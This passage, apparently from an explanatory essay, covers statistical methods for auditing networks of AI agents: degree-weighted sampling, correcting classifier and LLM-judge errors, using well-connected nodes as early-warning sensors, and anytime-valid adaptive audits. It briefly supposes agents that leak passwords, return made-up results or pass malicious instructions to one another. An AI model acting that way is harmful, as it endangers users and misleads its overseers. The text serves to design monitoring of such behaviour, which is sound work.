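Weighting by degree also makes some labelling errors count more than others. A false positive on an agent with 2 links has 25 times the weight of one on an agent with 50, so in the earlier audit of 200 draws, one false positive on a draw of a quiet agent would raise the estimate by 1.7 percentage points.

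Mistakes that cancel in an unweighted count may therefore not cancel in a weighted one. The language model that judged the recommendations in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which shifted the overall rate by only 4 points. Suppose a classifier of agents made the same number of mistakes, with all the false positives on agents with 2 links and all the false negatives on agents with 50. The false positives would add 8 × 1/2 = 4 to the weighted count of faulty agents, and the false negatives would remove 16 × 1/50 = 0.32. The weighted count would be too high, even though the unweighted count would be slightly too low.

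The Rogan–Gladen correction can deal with this if the error rates describe the same weighted population as the estimate. Suppose the classifier catches every faulty agent but wrongly flags 0.5% of sound busy agents and 4% of sound quiet ones, perhaps because a short history gives it less context. The weighted audit would flag 7.5% of agents. If the auditor measured the false-positive rate on an unweighted sample of conversations, the rate would be 1.7%, because busy agents would dominate the sample, and the corrected estimate would be 5.9%. If the auditor applied the main estimate's weights to that sample, the false-positive rate would be 3.7% and the corrected estimate 3.9%. Dobi and colleagues guard against this mismatch by drawing their validation items from the same probability sample as the items they measure.

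The validation sample also has to include units that the classifier did not flag. Auditors often check only the flagged cases, but *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) notes that this finds false positives and not misses. Nanda and colleagues required at least 80% of their classifiers' flags to be right, but don't report what share of misbehaviour the classifiers caught. If exactly 80% of the flagged trajectories were right, the classifiers correctly flagged about 23% of all trajectories. The true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 23% if they missed nothing, but about 47% if they missed half.

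An auditor with a random hand-checked sample can correct for the overall labelling error, much as Farahi and Vashistha do, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The simplest version in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* takes the rate that people found, adds the rate the classifier flagged in the full sample, and subtracts the rate it flagged in the hand-checked sample. If people find the behaviour in 4.2% of the hand-checked agents, and the classifier flags 6.5% of the full sample and 7.0% of the hand-checked agents, the estimate is 4.2 + 6.5 − 7.0 = 3.7%. In an audit that reached its agents through links, all three rates need inverse-probability weights.

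## When sampling well-connected units is worth doing

A degree-biased sample needs correcting before an auditor can estimate a rate from it, but it can be a good way to find problems. An auditor who wants to know whether any agent in a deployment leaks customers' passwords doesn't need a representative sample and may do better to check the agents that handle the most traffic.

Sampling busy agents makes rare failures easier to find when the auditor pays per agent rather than per conversation. Suppose every agent in the population of 1,000 leaks a password in 0.1% of its conversations. A program that scans the histories of 20 busy agents, with 50 conversations each, has a 63% chance of finding at least one leak. With 20 agents drawn uniformly, the chance is 13%, because most of them have only two conversations. If people read the transcripts and the auditor pays per conversation, 1,000 conversations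 from any agents give the same 63% chance.

When only some agents show the behaviour, the gain depends on whether those agents are busy or quiet. In the earlier audit, where 30 of the 39 faulty agents were busy, about 45 of 200 link-based draws would land on a faulty agent, compared with 8 of 200 uniform draws. If all 39 were quiet, only about 2 of the 200 link-based draws would.

### Early warning

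Christakis and Fowler (2010), in *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, used well-connected people to detect flu at Harvard in autumn 2009. They followed 319 randomly chosen students and 425 students whom the first group had named as friends. The outbreak ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends when measured by diagnoses at the university health service (95% confidence interval 9.9 to 16.6), but only 3.2 days earlier when measured by students' own reports of symptoms. With the diagnoses available at the time, an analyst could have detected the lead on day 16, which was 46 days before the estimated peak.

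The method works even if the friends are no more prone to flu, because well-connected people are, on average, fewer steps away from whoever falls ill first. The share of students who had been ill rose sooner among the friends, but the two groups later converged. An estimate of prevalence based on the friends would therefore have been too high in the middle of the outbreak and much closer by the end.

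Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, compared random Twitter users with accounts those users followed. The followed accounts used 30 of the 32 most widespread hashtags earlier, and the average lead was 7.1 days. Some of that lead came from activity alone, since the followed accounts sent 154 tweets each over six months and the random users sent 55. To test whether spread between users also contributed, the researchers shuffled the times of the tweets, which kept the difference in activity but destroyed any pattern of spread. For about 65% of a set of 24 new hashtags, the real lead fell outside the shuffled range, which suggests that those hashtags passed from user to user.

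An auditor of AI agents would need to make the same distinction. A malicious instruction that agents pass to one another could plausibly reach well-connected agents first. A fault in a new model version would simultaneously affect every agent running on it, and busy agents would show it sooner only because they have more conversations.

A group that gives early warning may or may not give a biased rate. *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026) compared random Twitter/X users with the accounts they retweeted around the 2024 US election. Links to news outlets rated by NewsGuard, a company that scores outlets' reliability, appeared among the retweeted accounts a median of 70 minutes earlier. But the two groups posted news of almost the same quality, with median scores of 91.25 for the retweeted accounts and 90 for the random users, because the quality of the news a user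 posted had little to do with their position in the network.

Sampling retweeted accounts also revealed a change that the random sample missed. Between June and October 2024, views per tweet linking to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among the retweeted accounts, with no such rise among random users. Angermaier and colleagues can't tell whether the platform's algorithm or its users caused this.

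### Where hubs are useful and where they mislead

If an auditor has a complete log, watching the busiest agents directly may give even earlier warning than watching neighbours of random ones. Lee and Jo describe a study by Sun and colleagues, who simulated an epidemic among 3 million bus passengers in Singapore. Monitoring the 0.01% of passengers with the most contacts gave earlier and more consistent warning than monitoring contacts of random passengers.

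Hubs are much less useful for tracking an average. In *Observing network dynamics through sentinel nodes*, MacLaren, Barzel and Masuda (2024) searched for small sets of nodes whose average state follows that of the whole network. In a social network of 62 dolphins, the average of four nodes with 1, 6, 7 and 8 links followed the network's average closely. Across 20 networks, the best sets typically combined nodes of low and middling degree and left out the largest hubs. MacLaren and colleagues point out that nodes useful for early warning are unlikely to be representative, since researchers choose them for behaving differently from the rest as a change approaches.

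The method needs a map of the network and a model of how its nodes affect one another, so it isn't a substitute for random sampling. In a test on brain scans, which required estimating the map and assuming the model, the error was only about 6% smaller than with random sets of nodes.

### When oversampling makes an estimate more precise

The earlier audit showed that weighted link-based draws can be more or less precise than uniform ones, and a formula shows which to expect. For the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator with m link-based draws, the variance of the estimated prevalence is

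(pμh − p²) / m,

where p and μ are again the true prevalence and the mean degree, and h is the average of 1/degree among the units that show the behaviour. For m uniform draws, it is (p − p²)/m. Link-based sampling is therefore more precise whenever μh is less than 1.

In the population of 1,000 agents where 30 busy agents and 9 quiet ones are faulty, μh is 0.89, so the gain is slight. If all 39 faulty agents are busy, μh is 0.14, and the standard error from 200 weighted draws falls to 0.43 percentage points, compared with 1.37 for uniform draws. If all 39 are quiet, μh is 3.4, which explains why weighted draws did so much worse in that case.

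Link-based sampling becomes the less precise method if just 11 of the 39 faulty agents have very few links, even though the faulty agents would still average more than five times as many links as agents overall. An auditor who knows that well-connected agents misbehave more often therefore can't assume that oversampling them will help, because a few faulty agents with very few links can add more variance than all the others remove.

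In *Tail-scope*, Eom and Jo (2014) found the same trade-off when they estimated how common each degree is in eight large networks, using samples of 1,000 nodes. Reweighted samples of neighbours gave better estimates than uniform samples for high degrees, which uniform sampling rarely finds, and worse estimates for low degrees. For a simulated network of a million nodes, they calculated that 500 uniform draws would cover degrees up to about 45, and 500 link-based draws up to about 1,000.

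Eom and Jo then combined the two methods by drawing half the sample uniformly and the other half from the pooled neighbours of those nodes. The average of the uniform and reweighted estimates was better than uniform sampling at high degrees and better than the neighbour sample at low degrees. They weighted the two estimates equally for simplicity, and suggest that varying the weight with degree might do better.

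### Asking units about their neighbours

A monitor can also cover more units per inspection by using each one to learn about its neighbours. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy, 2018) proposes this for election polls. The pollster asks people what share of the votes a candidate will get and assumes that they answer from what they see among their friends. In an AI audit, the monitor might read a coordinating agent's log and record the share of called agents that returned made-up results.

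The method can be very efficient when the behaviour is unrelated to the network. If the monitor finds its respondents by long random walks, the variance equals that of directly inspecting the same number of agents, divided by the mean degree. With a mean degree of 6.8, reading 100 logs would be as precise as inspecting 680 agents directly.

If degree and behaviour are correlated, the poll has the same bias as link-based sampling. A respondent with k neighbours is k times as likely to be chosen as one with a single neighbour, but each neighbour makes up only 1/k of the answer, so every link counts equally. In the population where 30 of the 39 faulty agents are busy, the poll's estimate would settle at 22.3%, and inspecting two random agents would have a smaller typical error than any number of polls.

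With weaker correlations, polling can still be better for small samples. At a correlation of 0.05 in the same population, with links formed at random, polling would beat direct inspection up to about 70 respondents. Nettasinghe and Krishnamurthy tested polling on five real social networks with correlations set to −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Their walk-based poll and a version that questions a random friend of a random person both had smaller errors than direct polling for samples under about 50. The random-friend version was the most accurate polling method when degree and trait were correlated.

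### Choosing cases as the results arrive

An auditor who finds two faults among agents that handle refunds will want to examine more of those agents. This makes ordinary significance tests unreliable, because an auditor who rechecks the result after every case and stops when it looks significant will eventually conclude that a sound system is faulty.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the auditor is testing the claim that a system is right at least 95% of the time in every group of cases that makes up at least 5% of use. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a group, and draws a random case from it. If the auditor bets that accuracy in that group is 80%, a failure multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.05 = 4 and a success multiplies it by 0.80/0.95 ≈ 0.84.

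If the claim is true, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Three failures in nine cases would bring it to about 23, so the auditor could reject the claim, regardless of why they picked those groups or stopped then. In experiments with science questions, an auditor who already knew where the fault was could reject the claim after 15 to 25 cases.

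This result shows that some group falls short, but it does not estimate the system's average performance. It also applies only to the kind of unit the auditor samples, such as conversations.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had a real fault, because they hadn't tested enough where the fault was. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass shows that a system is robust only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any failing group.

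### A mixed design for AI audits

An auditor can combine these methods by drawing one sample to estimate the rate and another for detection. The design below is a proposal derived from the statistics, and no one has tested it on deployed AI agents.

The auditor first chooses agents as the unit and draws a uniform sample from a register to estimate the rate. The auditor then draws a second sample by following links, to find cases. The auditor records each sampled agent's chance of selection under both methods, which requires looking up the degrees of the uniformly drawn agents too. If something suspicious turns up, the auditor can pursue it adaptively but should keep the extra cases out of both samples.

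The table compares ways of allocating 400 inspections in a deployment of 100,000 agents with the same proportions as the population of 1,000. The true prevalence of faulty agents is 3.9%, and the auditor knows the total number of agents. "Mostly busy" means that 30 in every 39 faulty agents are busy.

| Use of 400 inspections | Standard error, faulty agents mostly busy | Standard error, faulty agents all quiet | Faulty agents found, mostly busy | Faulty agents found, all quiet |
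|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uniform | 0.97 points | 0.97 points | 16 | 16 |
| All link-based, weighted | 0.91 | 1.81 | 88 | 5 |
| Half each, average of the two estimates | 0.94 | 1.45 | 52 | 10 |
| Half each, pooled | 0.69 | 1.21 | 52 | 10 |

In the last row, the auditor pools the samples and weights each inspection by one divided by the expected number of times that agent would be selected across both. The uniform half gives quiet agents a reasonable chance of selection, so a quiet agent has only 6.5 times the weight of a busy one, instead of 25 times. Pooling is more precise than simple averaging in both cases. It still does worse than a fully uniform sample if all the faulty agents are quiet, but it finds three times as many cases if most are busy.

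Before pooling, the auditor should compare the two weighted estimates. Both estimate the same prevalence, so a large gap suggests a mistake, such as wrong degrees in the log. With 200 inspections in each sample and most faulty agents busy, the gap from chance alone would be at most about 3.7 points in 95% of audits. If the register lists the agents correctly, the comparison would usually expose a log that splits each busy agent into five accounts, which raises the link-based estimate to 11.4%. It would rarely expose the off-by-one errors that lower the estimate to 3.2%. It also can't reveal agents missing from both samples, or a classifier that makes the same mistakes in each.

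Dividing the unweighted link-based rate by the uniform rate directly estimates the overstatement factor, which other auditors could use to judge link-based samples of similar deployments. Repeating the comparison every week would also provide a warning like the one Christakis and Fowler proposed for flu, in which officials would follow a group of friends and a random group and watch for the two to diverge. If the link-based rate rises while the uniform rate stays level, a behaviour may be starting to spread, although the same would happen if faulty agents became busier.
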